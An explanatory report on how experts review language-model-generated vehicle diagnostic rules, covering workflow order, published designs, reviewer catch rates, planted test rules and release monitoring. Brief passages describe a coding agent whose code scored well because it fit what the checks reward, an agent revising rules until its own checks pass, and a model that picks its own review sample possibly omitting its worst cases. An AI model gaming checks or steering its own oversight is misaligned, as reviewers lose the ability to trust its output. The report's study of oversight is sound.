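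Siddique compares this with three other ways of ordering the work:

| Order of work | Expected share of issues found | With Siddique's values |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, person reviews | a + (1 − a)fsrth | 68% |
| People and AI work separately, then a lead analyst merges the results | 1 − ρb − (1 − ρ)(1 − h)ᵏ(1 − a) | 88% |
| People do the analysis, AI does formatting and cross-references | h(1 − εδ) | 84% |
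| Person works first, then AI looks for gaps | h + (1 − h)c(1 − v)a | 90% |

In the second row, k is the number of people, ρ (0.3) is how strongly their errors correlate with the AI's, and b (0.4) is the chance of a shared blind spot. In the third row, ε (0.03) is the chance that real safety work ends up in the AI's share, and δ (0.5) is the fraction of issues this affects. In the last row, c (0.7) is the fraction of the AI's suggestions that the person accepts, and v (0.3) is how strongly the person's draft limits what the AI looks for.

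Siddique calls these percentages illustrative, says nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and asks for controlled studies. The bounds are calculated from formulas, so they are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. One assumption is that a reviewer keeps everything the AI got right. Another is that false findings don't count, so the model covers only omission errors.

Some of the comparisons are also uneven. The 88 per cent for separate work assumes three analysts, while the 68 per cent for reviewing a draft assumes one. With one analyst, separate work gives 84 per cent, slightly less than a person alone. With three, reviewing a draft gives 73 per cent. Siddique also states that reviewing a draft is no worse than working alone if the AI finds at least 74 per cent of the issues, but the paper's own formula and values give a threshold of 84 per cent.

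Time makes an even bigger difference. Siddique says that having less time also affects people who work before the AI does, but leaves this effect out of that formula. If they had only 60 per cent of the normal time, and h fell in proportion, the result would drop from 90 to 67 per cent, about the same as reviewing a draft. With full time for both, working first would give 90 per cent and reviewing a draft 70 per cent, so in this model working first helps only if managers allow enough time for it.

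Engineers can already "qualify" a software tool, which means showing that they can rely on it for safety work. Siddique's main recommendation, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is to qualify the whole workflow, because a thorough analysis and a quick look at a machine's draft can produce identical hazard tables. An assessor would ask in which order people and AI worked, whether the AI was good enough for that order, and where each finding came from. By this reasoning, evidence that reviewers work well with CAREP in one workflow would not cover a workflow in which they see the candidate earlier or have half the time.

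### Should the expert or the machine go first?

Research on other tasks gives some support for letting the person decide first. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely less on AI when they must decide before seeing its recommendation. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

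*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, compared physicians who saw an AI's analysis before writing their own with physicians who wrote their own first. It did not clearly show which order was better. The 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent, and those who wrote their own first scored 82 per cent. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points but not one of 3. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about 9 points higher.

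The trial doesn't refute Siddique, whose example has a person who is better than the AI. Physicians in the trial scored 75 per cent without AI, and the AI alone scored 87 per cent. Siddique's formula predicts no harm from the AI going first when it is that much stronger. An expert who knows a vehicle well and faces an unfamiliar fault may be closer to Siddique's example.

The trial also showed that a language model can anchor on a person's answers. When physicians entered their own diagnoses along with the case, the AI's list was meant to be independent, but it included all three of theirs in 48 per cent of sampled cases. When the AI went first, this happened in 3 per cent. An agent that has seen an expert's draft rule might likewise repeat the draft's gaps, so the agent should finish its own candidate rule before it receives the expert's version.

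None of these studies had engineers review generated diagnostic rules, and the CAREP tests had no reviewers. The nearest comparison is the SAIC experiment with nuclear-power systems, where groups without a checking tool found only about a third of the planted faults. The rules in that experiment came without a fluent explanation of why they were right. A carmaker could test its own reviewers the same way by adding candidate rules that contain known errors to their work, some with a wrong code and others with a missing code.

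## Which designs with a human in the loop have been published?

In most published designs, a language model drafts or sorts technical material and an expert decides what to keep. The design closest to diagnostic rules helps experts inspect the software that sets fault codes. Others support hazard analysis at carmakers, fault models for aerospace and nuclear systems, and army truck maintenance. Neither these studies nor the CAREP papers test how well people review generated diagnostic rules.

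### Scores that tell experts where to look first

Zhang and colleagues, a team from the University of Waterloo, the software company Wind River and the supplier Aptiv, used a language model to look for fault-code routines that don't match their written requirements. Each of the 89 routines went through four steps:

1. Software replaced abbreviations with full terms from a table that experts had compiled. For example, "WID23" became "Engine temperature threshold exceeded".
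2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned the code into a short structured description, including the conditions under which the test runs and what the software does when it does or doesn't find the fault.
3. The same model compared each field of the description with the requirement and gave a similarity score from 0 to 1, with a reason.
4. Software averaged the scores for the routine.

Experts, including senior test engineers, then looked at the descriptions and scores and decided whether each mismatch was real. The scores determined only the order of inspection, not whether a routine was accepted or rejected.

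| Average score | Routines | Confirmed mismatches | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.6 to 0.75 | 31 | 14 | 45% |
| Above 0.75 | 55 | 0 | 0% |

The paper gives a precision of more than 75 per cent for the middle group, but 14 out of 31 is about 45 per cent. Experts could still use the scores to find all 17 known mismatches by inspecting 34 routines instead of 89.

The 0.6 threshold may not separate new routines as well. The team chose it after comparing the scores of these same 89 routines with the experts' findings, which partly explains the perfect result below it. That result is also only three out of three, which would be compatible with a true share as low as 37 per cent even if the threshold had been fixed in advance.

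The high-scoring group matters most for safety, because experts will inspect it last or skip it when time is short. Even with no mismatches in 55 routines, the true mismatch rate could be about 5 per cent. According to the paper, the team verified all 55 as consistent, but its description of the validation process mentions only routines the pipeline had flagged.

Averaging can also hide a serious mistake. If four fields match perfectly and the fifth, a wrong temperature limit, scores 0.2, the routine averages 0.84 and is classed as safe. Zhang's group recognises this and recommends giving more weight to the fields where a mismatch is most dangerous.

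The experts saw the model's scores before they judged the routines, so the scores may have anchored their judgments. A fairer test would have some experts judge the same routines without the scores. The paper says the method took less effort but doesn't report how long the inspections took.

### Experts who approve a model built from manuals

*Agentic LLMs for Scalable, Verifiable System Health Digital Twins* (Norton, Pattipati and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline from Qualtech Systems, an American maker of diagnostic software. Language-model agents use technical manuals, schematics and tables of known failures to build a causal model, a graph that links each component to the ways it can fail, the effects of each failure and the tests that can detect it. Separate reasoning software then uses the graph to find the most probable fault from a set of test results. The paper gives examples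 from vehicles and aerospace, and describes deployments in aerospace and space systems.

The agents mark ambiguous or low-confidence parts of a draft model for the expert to review. The expert can trace every part to its source document, and nothing enters the model without the expert's approval. The marks don't help the expert find mistakes that the agents made confidently.

The same process applies after release. When a repair fails or a new kind of fault appears, the agents study the service reports and propose a change, which an expert approves or rejects. Every change must cite an authorising document. Engineers then retest the model on past "Gold Standard" cases to check that it still finds the faults it found before. They keep separate versions for different fleet configurations. Permission to run a diagnosis is separate from permission to validate the model or manage the agents.

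This is the most complete approval process among these designs, but the evidence for it comes from the vendor. Norton and colleagues report that modelling was up to 17 times faster than by hand, with 92 per cent accuracy and 91 per cent completeness, and that engineering effort fell by up to 80 per cent. An 80 per cent saving would make the work only five times faster, so the two figures must measure different things. Perhaps the 17-fold figure leaves out some of the experts' work.

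It is also unclear whether the accuracy figures describe the agents' drafts, in which experts still had to find the missing 9 per cent, or the models that experts had approved, in which they had already failed to find it.

Norton's team would like future models to update some numbers automatically, such as failure rates and the reliability of tests, while people continue to approve changes to the structure. But a change in the numbers can alter a diagnosis as much as a change in the structure. Suppose the records for an ABS fault show 300 corroded connectors and 100 defective modules, so the software suggests the connector first. A misleading label then leads technicians to replace 500 sound modules and record each as a module failure. The records now show 300 connector failures and 600 module failures, so the software suggests the module first, although nobody has changed the structure.

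Expert review is optional in a similar design for nuclear power. In *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework*, Marandi, Hu and Modarres (2025) had GPT-4 build a model of a plant's auxiliary feedwater system from its documentation. GPT-4 got more than 90 per cent of the key elements right. Experts can refine the model by adding their knowledge.

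### Hazard analysis at Volvo Cars

Experts from carmakers have reviewed a language model's work in hazard analysis, which is a different task from diagnosis. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers combine possible malfunctions with driving situations, rate the risk of each combination and write safety goals, which are top-level requirements for preventing harm. Researchers at Volvo Cars, the software company Zenseact and two Swedish universities published a first automated version of this process in *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024).

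*Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of an improved version of an earlier design. An engineer enters a description of a vehicle function. A script then passes GPT-4's output from one step to the next without anyone looking at it, and experts see only the finished table.

Without any instructions, GPT-4 listed reasonable hazards for automatic emergency braking, which is well covered in public documents, but not for a newer function that steers around obstacles. The researchers therefore used the newer function for the main test. A diagnostic agent could likewise look better than it is if it is tested on well-known faults.

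Nine safety experts from three companies reviewed 20 hazardous events without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. They made 71 comments. One expert noticed that a truck approached from the left in the scenario but was described as "a large stationary object" in the reasoning about severity. Another asked whether the analysis had covered sharp turns. A third found it hard to tell whether the list of scenarios was complete but admitted, after learning that AI was involved, that people have no systematic method for checking this either.

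The blind review kept prejudice against AI out of the comments, but a reviewer at work will usually know that a machine wrote the draft and may trust it more or less for that reason. Another weakness is that, according to the paper, the language model chose which events the experts would see, with an instruction to make them diverse. A model that picks its own sample might leave out the cases it handled worst. However, Nouri (2026) describes the selection as random in *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work.

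In a second trial, four members of a safety team each tried the tool for one or two hours on a function from their own company. For each hazardous event, the tool now offered four kinds of safety goal: preventing the malfunction, avoiding the situation, making the event easier to control, and reducing the harm. It also searched existing goals to avoid duplicates, and gave background and assumptions, which all four participants used.

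Some of the suggested goals were irrelevant, but one participant would rather sort through too many options than miss a good one. Nouri and colleagues agreed and left the filtering to people, even though it takes time. CAREP's five candidate rules involve the same trade-off.

The paper compares one day for the tool with months for human experts. The day doesn't include expert review, so the real saving is smaller by an unknown amount.

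Nouri's thesis extends the approach to software. A language model writes code for a driving function, a simulator tests it, and the model uses the test report to correct the code before an engineer sees it. This loop increased the number of passed tests by 9.2 per cent. Nouri still considers human review necessary and advises against automating the safety argument (the document that explains why a product is safe enough) because writing it is the last chance to notice missing evidence.

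### Which parts of a draft need an expert most?

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer language models, including GPT-5.5, on parts of a hazard analysis for 1,000 test cases from industry in which a car produced drive force that the driver had not asked for. The models almost always identified the people at risk. The best score for explaining how the situation leads to the hazardous event was only 0.20 out of 1, yet the paper surprisingly describes the models as generally good at this.

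The models were also poor at rating risk. Engineers rate how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table in the standard ISO 26262 converts these ratings into a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.26. This score gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A program with a few fixed rules scored 0.17 and beat 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

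Across all nine models, asking for an explanation of the reasoning first raised the share of level A to C cases wrongly rated as QM, a dangerous error, from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent. Written reasoning gives a reviewer more to check, but in this test it also made the drafts worse.

Wu and colleagues recommend that experts focus on details of the situation that the model left out and on its ratings of how easily people could avoid harm. In one example, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The model rated the situation as very hard to control, which raised the safety level from B to D. The study didn't test whether experts who follow this advice catch more errors.

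It does contain a rare figure on how often human reviewers agree. Two safety engineers separately checked each case in the dataset and agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and a senior engineer settled their disagreements. The answers they checked had already passed an internal review, so agreement on a language model's unreviewed draft might well be lower.

### Assistants for technicians

*An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, by Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, presents a maintenance assistant for army trucks. It appeared at the 2025 conference of the Prognostics and Health Management Society. The user describes a problem in ordinary words, such as "truck feels sluggish", and gets a list of possible faults from a manual with 224 entries. The user can then inspect the truck.

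A plain text search put the right fault on the list in 86 per cent of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, reached 70 per cent when it chose from the manual's list of faults, and 57 to 64 per cent when it also received passages from the manual. The comparison probably favours the search, because another language model wrote the 300 test descriptions from the manual's text. The language models sometimes did better when the wording differed from the manual's, for example by linking a temperature gauge in the red zone to "Engine Overheats".

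No technician took part. In an earlier project, the same group had found that having experts check the results took too much time and money, so this time a second language model graded the suggestions. Its grades were far too high. In the set-up where the right fault was on the list of suggestions 57 per cent of the time, they put the figure at 85 per cent.

*Causal-Aware LLM Agents for PHM Co-pilots Health Monitoring and Intervention Planning* describes a system in which a language model proposes faults and repair steps, a causal model ranks them by how likely they are to solve the problem, and an "Evaluator Agent" checks the recommendations. The abstract reports better relevance, consistency and safety but mentions no human reviewer.

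The German workshop project *autowerkstatt4null*, which uses machine learning rather than a language model, gives the technician a more active part. A program shows the technician where to connect an oscilloscope, which displays how a voltage changes over time. A server then analyses the recording and returns a diagnosis. The technician therefore adds new evidence from the car instead of relying only on data already collected, as someone approving a rule at a desk must. For the ABS fault, a measurement at the connector could show a brief interruption that left no fault code.

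### From prototypes to daily use

Most of these designs are still prototypes. Zhang's industrial partner plans to use the scores in quality assurance, at first only to decide what experts inspect. The 2024 paper by Nouri and colleagues states that no production project at Volvo Cars used its pipeline or results.

BMW's service for owners is already in use. When an expert phones an owner about an urgent matter, the expert might learn that it was a false alarm, for instance if the owner has just had the part replaced. These calls can't uncover missed faults, since nobody calls the owner of an unflagged car.

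*Generation and Verification* (2026) presents a coding assistant for safety-critical automotive software that lets developers run the same rule checks as the agent. The generated code scored better than code that the company's engineers had written and shipped, but the researchers found that the higher score reflected what the checks reward rather than better code. In daily use, a reviewer who reruns the agent's own checks on a diagnostic rule will probably see it pass too, because the agent has already revised the rule until it passed.

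### What almost nobody measures

When experts review the output, the model nearly always works first, the order that did worst in Siddique's calculations. The designs also tend to use ordinary software for exact work, such as combining every malfunction with every driving situation. The papers generally recommend that a person make the final decision, but report very little about how well that person does it.

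| Design | People in the test | Reviewers' error rate | Review time | Results in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts, number not given | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Norton and colleagues | Experts, number not given | Not reported | Not reported separately | 17% fewer needless part removals |
| Nouri and colleagues (2024) | 9, then 4 | Not reported | Trial sessions of 1 to 2 hours | Not used in production |
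| Lukens and colleagues | None | – | – | – |
| CAREP | None | – | – | – |

Review time decides whether a design is practical. If CAREP wrote five candidates for each of the 474 error patterns in its dataset, experts would have 2,370 rules to read. One person would need about five weeks to review them at five minutes each, or about thirty weeks at half an hour each. With a thirty-week review, a manager might be tempted to have experts read only the first candidate for each pattern.

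Researchers could use existing reviews to estimate how many problems reviewers miss. Suppose two experts separately review the same draft rules and each finds eight problems, four of them in common. The second expert found half of the problems the first one found, so each probably finds about half of all problems. That suggests a total of about 16, of which the two have found 12 and missed 4. The true total is probably higher, because some problems are hard for everyone to see. Nouri's group had nine reviews of the same 20 events, which would have been enough for such an estimate.

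Results from vehicles in use are the hardest to get. The only figure in the table comes from Qualtech. It covers one kind of false alarm, in which technicians removed parts that weren't faulty, but it doesn't cover missed faults.

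## What should happen before a rule is approved?

Before a carmaker approves a rule, a qualified reviewer should record an initial opinion of the fault, check the rule against real cars, and accept or reject it with written reasons. Rules for severe faults need a second reviewer who doesn't know the first reviewer's verdict. Reviewers will still approve some wrong rules. If 30 of 100 candidate rules are wrong and reviewers catch 80 per cent of those, about 8 per cent of the approved rules are wrong.

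The CAREP papers stop at the candidate rule, so a carmaker would have to assemble an approval procedure from practices in other fields. Some steps are well established there, while others are only inferences:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Software compiles a review file | Existing diagnostic systems supply parts of it; the full list is an inference |
| The reviewer records an opinion before seeing the candidate | Tested in medicine and online experiments, with mixed results |
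| A second reviewer judges rules for severe faults without knowing the first verdict | Practised in forensic science |
| Reviewers record their reasons | Recommended for diagnostic models and safety analysis |
| Reviewers can reject a rule without penalty | Inference |
| The maker plants known-bad rules among the candidates | Established in airport screening |
| The maker limits how many candidates reach reviewers | Inferred from limits on screening time at airports |

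### A file that shows where the rule fails

CAREP already produces part of what a reviewer needs. Math and colleagues have it give a reason and a confidence level for each rule and cite the files it used, such as the code descriptions or the list of known rules. Abboush and colleagues argue that reasons like these let an engineer accept or reject a diagnosis on technical grounds. But language models tend to favour rules that sound plausible, so the reviewer also needs data from cars that could prove the rule wrong.

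Suppose the agent has left the exception for the wheel-speed signal out of the ABS rule and proposes dtc1 AND dtc2 AND NOT dtc3. The file could contain the following:

| Item | In this example | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in words | "Lost contact with the ABS module and low voltage there, but no weak battery" | A misplaced NOT or bracket |
| Matching cars | The 240 cars that the rule flags, with repair records | False alarms and wrong labels |
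| Near-miss cars | The 3,060 cars that only code 3 keeps from matching | Missing exceptions |
| Counterexamples | Cars with confirmed corrosion that the rule doesn't flag, and flagged cars with dry connectors | Definite errors |
| Test results | Logical checks, results on withheld cars, and the number of candidates tried on them | Weak or overused evidence |
| Rival candidates | The same rule with "OR dtc4" added | A better formula |
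| Sources | The descriptions and known rules that the agent retrieved | Conditions copied from another fault |
| Versions | The model, prompt, fleet data and rule database | Other rules with the same flaw |

An ordinary program should translate the rule's formula into words. If the language model did it, the description might match the intended rule even when the formula does something else.

The near-miss cars are the most useful item here, but only if the software selects them well. Of the 3,060 cars, 3,000 have nothing worse than a weak battery and 60 have corroded connectors. A random sample of 20 would include none of the 60 about two-thirds of the time. If the software groups the cars by their other codes, all 60 appear together, because each also has an implausible wheel-speed signal. The repair records for that group would then repeatedly show corroded connectors.

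A rule's file should also keep facts, such as "code 2 appeared four seconds after code 1", separate from interpretations, such as "the connector was losing power". *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a similar separation in a system whose agents look for the causes of software failures in autonomous heavy vehicles. The system first combines logs and sensor data into one timeline that separates raw measurements from the agents' interpretations.

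Rival candidate rules are worth including because CAREP's first choice is often not its best. However, its five candidates all come from the same model and the same list of codes, so a code missing from the list will probably be missing from all five. The heavy-vehicle system gives each of its analyst agents a different fixed method for finding causes. A carmaker could similarly include a rule from a decision tree, which might fail in different ways from the language model.

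### Who should review it?

A reviewer of the ABS rule needs to know how the module and its connector fail, when the control unit stores each code, and what the fleet data leaves out. Few people know all of this well. Siddique makes the same point about safety engineering, where a certified engineer may know the standards but have seen few failures in the field, and the reverse may be true of a field expert. For a severe fault, it makes sense to pair people with different backgrounds, such as a brake engineer and someone who has diagnosed these cars in a workshop.

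The reviewer shouldn't be the person who set up the agent, or anyone whose bonus depends on how many rules the maker releases. Both restrictions are inferences from ordinary conflicts of interest, though safety standards also define formal levels of independence.

### Should the reviewer decide first?

The evidence for asking people to answer before they see the machine's answer is weaker than it once looked. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. They were also shown predictions from an apparent AI, which the researchers had set to be wrong in 4 of 15 cases. Participants who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction had about 60 per cent higher odds of accepting its wrong predictions. They also took 16.4 minutes on average instead of 13.8.

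These participants were online workers with nothing at stake, and their first answers were less accurate than the AI's. The result is still surprising, because people with little interest in a task might be expected to keep their first answer. Spillner and colleagues cite three earlier studies with more favourable results for deciding first. In one of them, *Who Goes First?* (2022), veterinary radiologists who diagnosed images before seeing the AI's findings changed few of their diagnoses. They also asked for fewer second opinions when they disagreed with the AI. When they had made a finding that the AI had not, they wanted a second opinion in 6 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for colleagues who saw the AI's findings from the start.

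Deciding first may therefore make some people more stubborn and others more trusting. For diagnostic rules, a first opinion is still worth having because it helps reviewers notice omissions. If an expert has written that a weak battery can hide a bad connector, and the candidate rule has no exception for this, a reviewer can see the gap by comparing the two.

The first opinion can be short. Before seeing the candidate rule, the reviewer looks at data from affected cars and lists the likely causes, the codes each should produce and the conditions that could imitate them. The software then shows the candidate and highlights every difference from the reviewer's list. Everett and colleagues used a similar display, in which an AI showed where its diagnoses agreed and disagreed with the physician's and commented on each. Among physicians who had answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and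 next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

People who decide first may be slow to seek a second opinion, so a major disagreement with the candidate rule should automatically lead to one, even if the fault is minor. This recommendation is an inference and would need testing.

The agent also has to finish its candidate rule before it sees the reviewer's notes, because language models, like people, can anchor on early suggestions. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* cites an analysis of 48,000 simulated diagnostic runs in which agents rarely dropped an early theory or a hint from the prompt, even when later evidence contradicted it. When a person's fault report names a suspected cause, the system described in the paper therefore shows that cause to only one of its analyst agents.

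### How many wrong rules get through?

Suppose an agent proposes 100 rules, 30 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the wrong ones and accept all the sound ones.

1. The reviewers reject 24 of the 30 wrong rules and approve 6.
2. They also approve the 70 sound rules, which makes 76 approved rules.
3. The share of approved rules that are wrong is 6 / 76, or about 8 per cent.

In general, if w is the share of candidates that are wrong, c the catch rate and a the share of sound rules that reviewers accept, the share of approved rules that are wrong is

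w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)a]

With 30 wrong candidates and no sound ones rejected, the catch rate changes the result as follows:

| Catch rate | Wrong rules approved | Share of approved rules that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15 | 18% |
| 80% | 6 | 8% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 2% |

The quality of the candidates matters just as much. If 60 of the 100 were wrong, the same reviewers would approve 12 wrong rules and 40 sound ones, so 23 per cent of the approved rules would be wrong. Nobody has published the share of wrong candidates for CAREP, but its rules lacked codes so often in the test that 30 per cent could easily be too low. In practice, reviewers would also repair some candidates instead of rejecting them, which can introduce new errors.

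A second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If each misses 20 per cent of wrong rules and either can block a rule, the chance that both miss the same one is

m² + φm(1 − m)

where m is the miss rate, here 0.2, and φ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one reviewer's misses reveal nothing about the other's, and 1 means that they always miss the same rules.

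| Correlation | Wrong rules approved, out of 30 | Share of approved rules that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.7% |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 6 | 7.9% |

If two reviewers read the same persuasive explanation or trained in the same department, the correlation between their errors will probably be well above zero. Choosing reviewers with different backgrounds should reduce it. So should hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer, who may otherwise do little more than confirm a senior colleague's approval. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015) introduced blind second reviews for firearms evidence.

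With double review, the maker also loses more sound rules. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of them, independently of the other, the maker loses about 13 of the 70 instead of 7. Some real faults then go undetected for longer. When two reviewers disagree about a severe fault, it is therefore better to get new evidence, for example by opening some connectors, than to discard the rule or let a manager decide.

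### Written reasons and the right to say no

The review record should state which cars the reviewer looked at, what would have led to a rejection, what the reviewer changed, and any remaining doubts. A ticked box doesn't show even how long the reviewer spent on the rule. If the rule later fails, engineers can use the record to find out whether the reviewer lacked a piece of evidence or misjudged it. Norton and colleagues also recommend that a named authority or team own a diagnostic model and approve its updates, so that someone is clearly responsible.

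Reviewers need to be able to reject rules often and without a manager's consent. If an agent gets 30 rules in 100 wrong, reviewers should reject about 30. If managers count approvals as output and rejections as delay, reviewers will probably start to approve doubtful rules. A rule should stay unapproved until someone decides on it, however long that takes. None of the vehicle studies tests these protections, but they take little effort.

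### How can a carmaker measure the catch rate?

The calculation is only useful if the maker knows what share of wrong rules its reviewers catch. The maker can measure this by planting rules it knows to be wrong among the real candidates and counting how many the reviewers catch. Real mistakes are a poor guide because the ones reviewers miss may not be discovered for years.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. It records whether the screener notices and immediately shows them the result. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people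 tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones, so the planted items measured a real skill.

But the screeners found only 79 per cent of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for projected items. Some projected images are easier to notice because they look artificial. A carmaker should similarly expect its reviewers to do worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

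Forensic laboratories use planted cases too. The Houston Forensic Science Center mixed test samples into its work on firearms, drugs and toxicology in 2015, so that analysts didn't know whether a case was real.

Planted rules should look realistic, so each needs a complete review file, including a fluent explanation by the agent. Rejected candidates from earlier months are a good source of bad rules, because the agent made those mistakes itself. The bad ones should cover missing codes, lost exceptions, unnecessary conditions and wrong labels, since a reviewer who is good at finding one kind of mistake may be poor at finding another. The maker also needs to plant some rules it knows are sound, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Someone outside the review team has to keep a list of the planted rules, and the release software must block every bad rule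 on that list, even if a reviewer approves it.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about how many wrong rules reviewers catch. If they catch 18 of 20 planted rules, the measured catch rate is 90 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 per cent. If 30 of every 100 candidate rules are wrong, anywhere from 0.5 to 12 per cent of approved rules could then be wrong. Catching 180 of 200 would narrow the interval to between 85 and 94 per cent, but a team that receives two planted rules a week would need almost two years to reach 200.

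Comparing individuals takes even more tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences in skill. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 while the images were hard enough. Averaged over the four years, a reliability of 0.9 took 481 tests. By the formula they used, 20 tests would give only about 0.3. If reviewers differ from one another about as much as screeners do, results from 20 planted rules give some information about the team but aren't a fair basis for anyone's bonus.

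The tests can also become less reliable over time. At the airport, the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, probably because screeners' scores approached the maximum and so differed less. Either the screeners had improved or they had come to know the images. Buser's group recommends replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 per cent.

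Planted rules would also help if the agent improved. Serious errors would then be rare, and people are more likely to overlook what they rarely see. The plants keep reviewers used to finding them. However, when screeners learn that a bag contains no projected item, they may wrongly assume it is safe. A message that a candidate was "not a test" could mislead a reviewer in the same way, so reviewers should get feedback only on planted rules.

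### What if the agent is faster than its reviewers?

An agent can propose rules much faster than people can check them. Suppose a careful review takes three hours and a reviewer has 24 hours a week, enough for eight candidates. If the agent sends 40, the reviewer has 36 minutes for each. If these shorter reviews catch 50 per cent of wrong rules instead of 80, and 30 per cent of candidates are wrong, the reviewer approves six wrong rules a week. With a limit of eight candidates a week, the reviewer would approve about one wrong rule every two weeks.

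The drop to 50 per cent is invented, but haste can affect people's judgement, as it did in the pathology test by Rosbach and colleagues. CASRA (2018), a Zurich research centre for aviation security, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate fell by 2 per cent after ten minutes when workload was high, and then fell faster. The European Union lets screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. The 20-minute limit doesn't transfer to reviewing rules, which takes hours of thought. A carmaker would have to find its own limit by comparing the share of planted rules its reviewers catch in busy and quiet weeks.

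The simplest safeguard is to stop the agent when the queue reaches a set length, such as one week of careful review. This also delays sound rules, so the queue should be ordered by severity, with brake faults ahead of a faulty reading lamp. A person should set the severity, because language models often rated dangerous situations as harmless in the hazard-analysis test by Wu and colleagues. The agent's confidence is a poor basis for the order, because its most confident mistakes would get the least attention.

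The maker can also cut the number of candidates per error pattern. In the CAREP test, the best of the first three rules had the same average truth-table scores as the best of all five, and code recall fell only from 0.61 to 0.57. With three candidates for each of the 474 patterns, reviewers would have 1,422 rules to read instead of 2,370.

### Does full review cancel the savings?

For some rules, an agent is not worth using if experts have to study the fault, check the rule and then have a colleague repeat the work. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to write a rule by hand, while a first opinion and two reviews of a candidate take 14 hours in total. Ten rules take 400 hours by hand. With the agent, they take 140 hours of review, plus 40 for each rejected candidate that an expert has to replace. With three rejections, the total is 260 hours, a saving of 35 per cent. With seven, it is 420 hours,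 20 more than writing all ten rules by hand.

The savings therefore depend mostly on how good the candidate rules are. The 14 hours is an invented figure, but the first opinion may take up only a small part of the total time. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis took 688 seconds per case, and those who saw it first took 631. That difference could be due to chance. Even a rejected candidate can save time, because the software has already collected the affected cars and near misses that the expert needs.

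Vendors' figures are much more optimistic. Norton and colleagues report a saving of up to 80 per cent, and Siddique mentions firms that promise to cut certification work by 60 to 80 per cent. A manager who sets the schedule by such figures will probably shorten the review, and if nobody notices the loss, the next schedule could be shorter still. Siddique argues that setting the minimum time for analysis is itself a safety decision. For diagnostic rules, this would mean that the people responsible for safety set the review time and a project manager can't reduce it to meet a deadline.

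A maker can more safely save review time on rules for minor faults. One reviewer and a shorter file may be enough for a rule that only suggests checking a seat heater at the next service. Full review of a rule for a brake fault may take as long as writing the rule by hand, in which case the agent is useful mainly if it finds patterns that the experts overlooked.

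## How should a rule be watched after release?

A carmaker should release an approved rule to part of the fleet first, put a named engineer in charge of it, and keep comparing its flags with what technicians find. This will expose most false alarms. Missed faults are much harder to notice, because hardly anyone inspects a car that a rule hasn't flagged. In three series of recalls since 2020, carmakers learned only after more cars had burned that their diagnostic software had missed dangerous batteries.

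Reports to the US regulator describe these recalls in detail, but carmakers have published little about how they maintain diagnostic rules. Most of the release steps and alarm levels proposed here are therefore inferences, and their numbers are invented.

### Why an approved rule decays

A rule can become less accurate after release because the cars change while its formula stays the same. The ABS rule, dtc1 AND dtc2 AND (NOT dtc3 OR dtc4), depends on the conditions under which each control unit stores a code. If a software update makes the other units wait ten seconds instead of two before they store dtc1, the lost-communication code, the rule will miss every interruption shorter than ten seconds. If an update instead raises the voltage limit for dtc2, the rule will match more cars that have no fault.

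New parts can have the same effect. A second supplier's ABS module might use dtc4's number for a worn brake pad. The exception for an implausible wheel-speed signal would then apply to cars with worn pads and a weak battery.

Successful repairs can make a rule look less accurate. Suppose the rule flags 400 cars in its first year, 300 with corroded connectors and 100 sound ones, so its positive predictive value is 75 per cent. Workshops then fit sealed connectors, and only 30 more cars develop corrosion in the second year. The rule flags those 30 and about 100 sound cars, so its positive predictive value drops to 23 per cent, although nobody has changed the formula or the codes.

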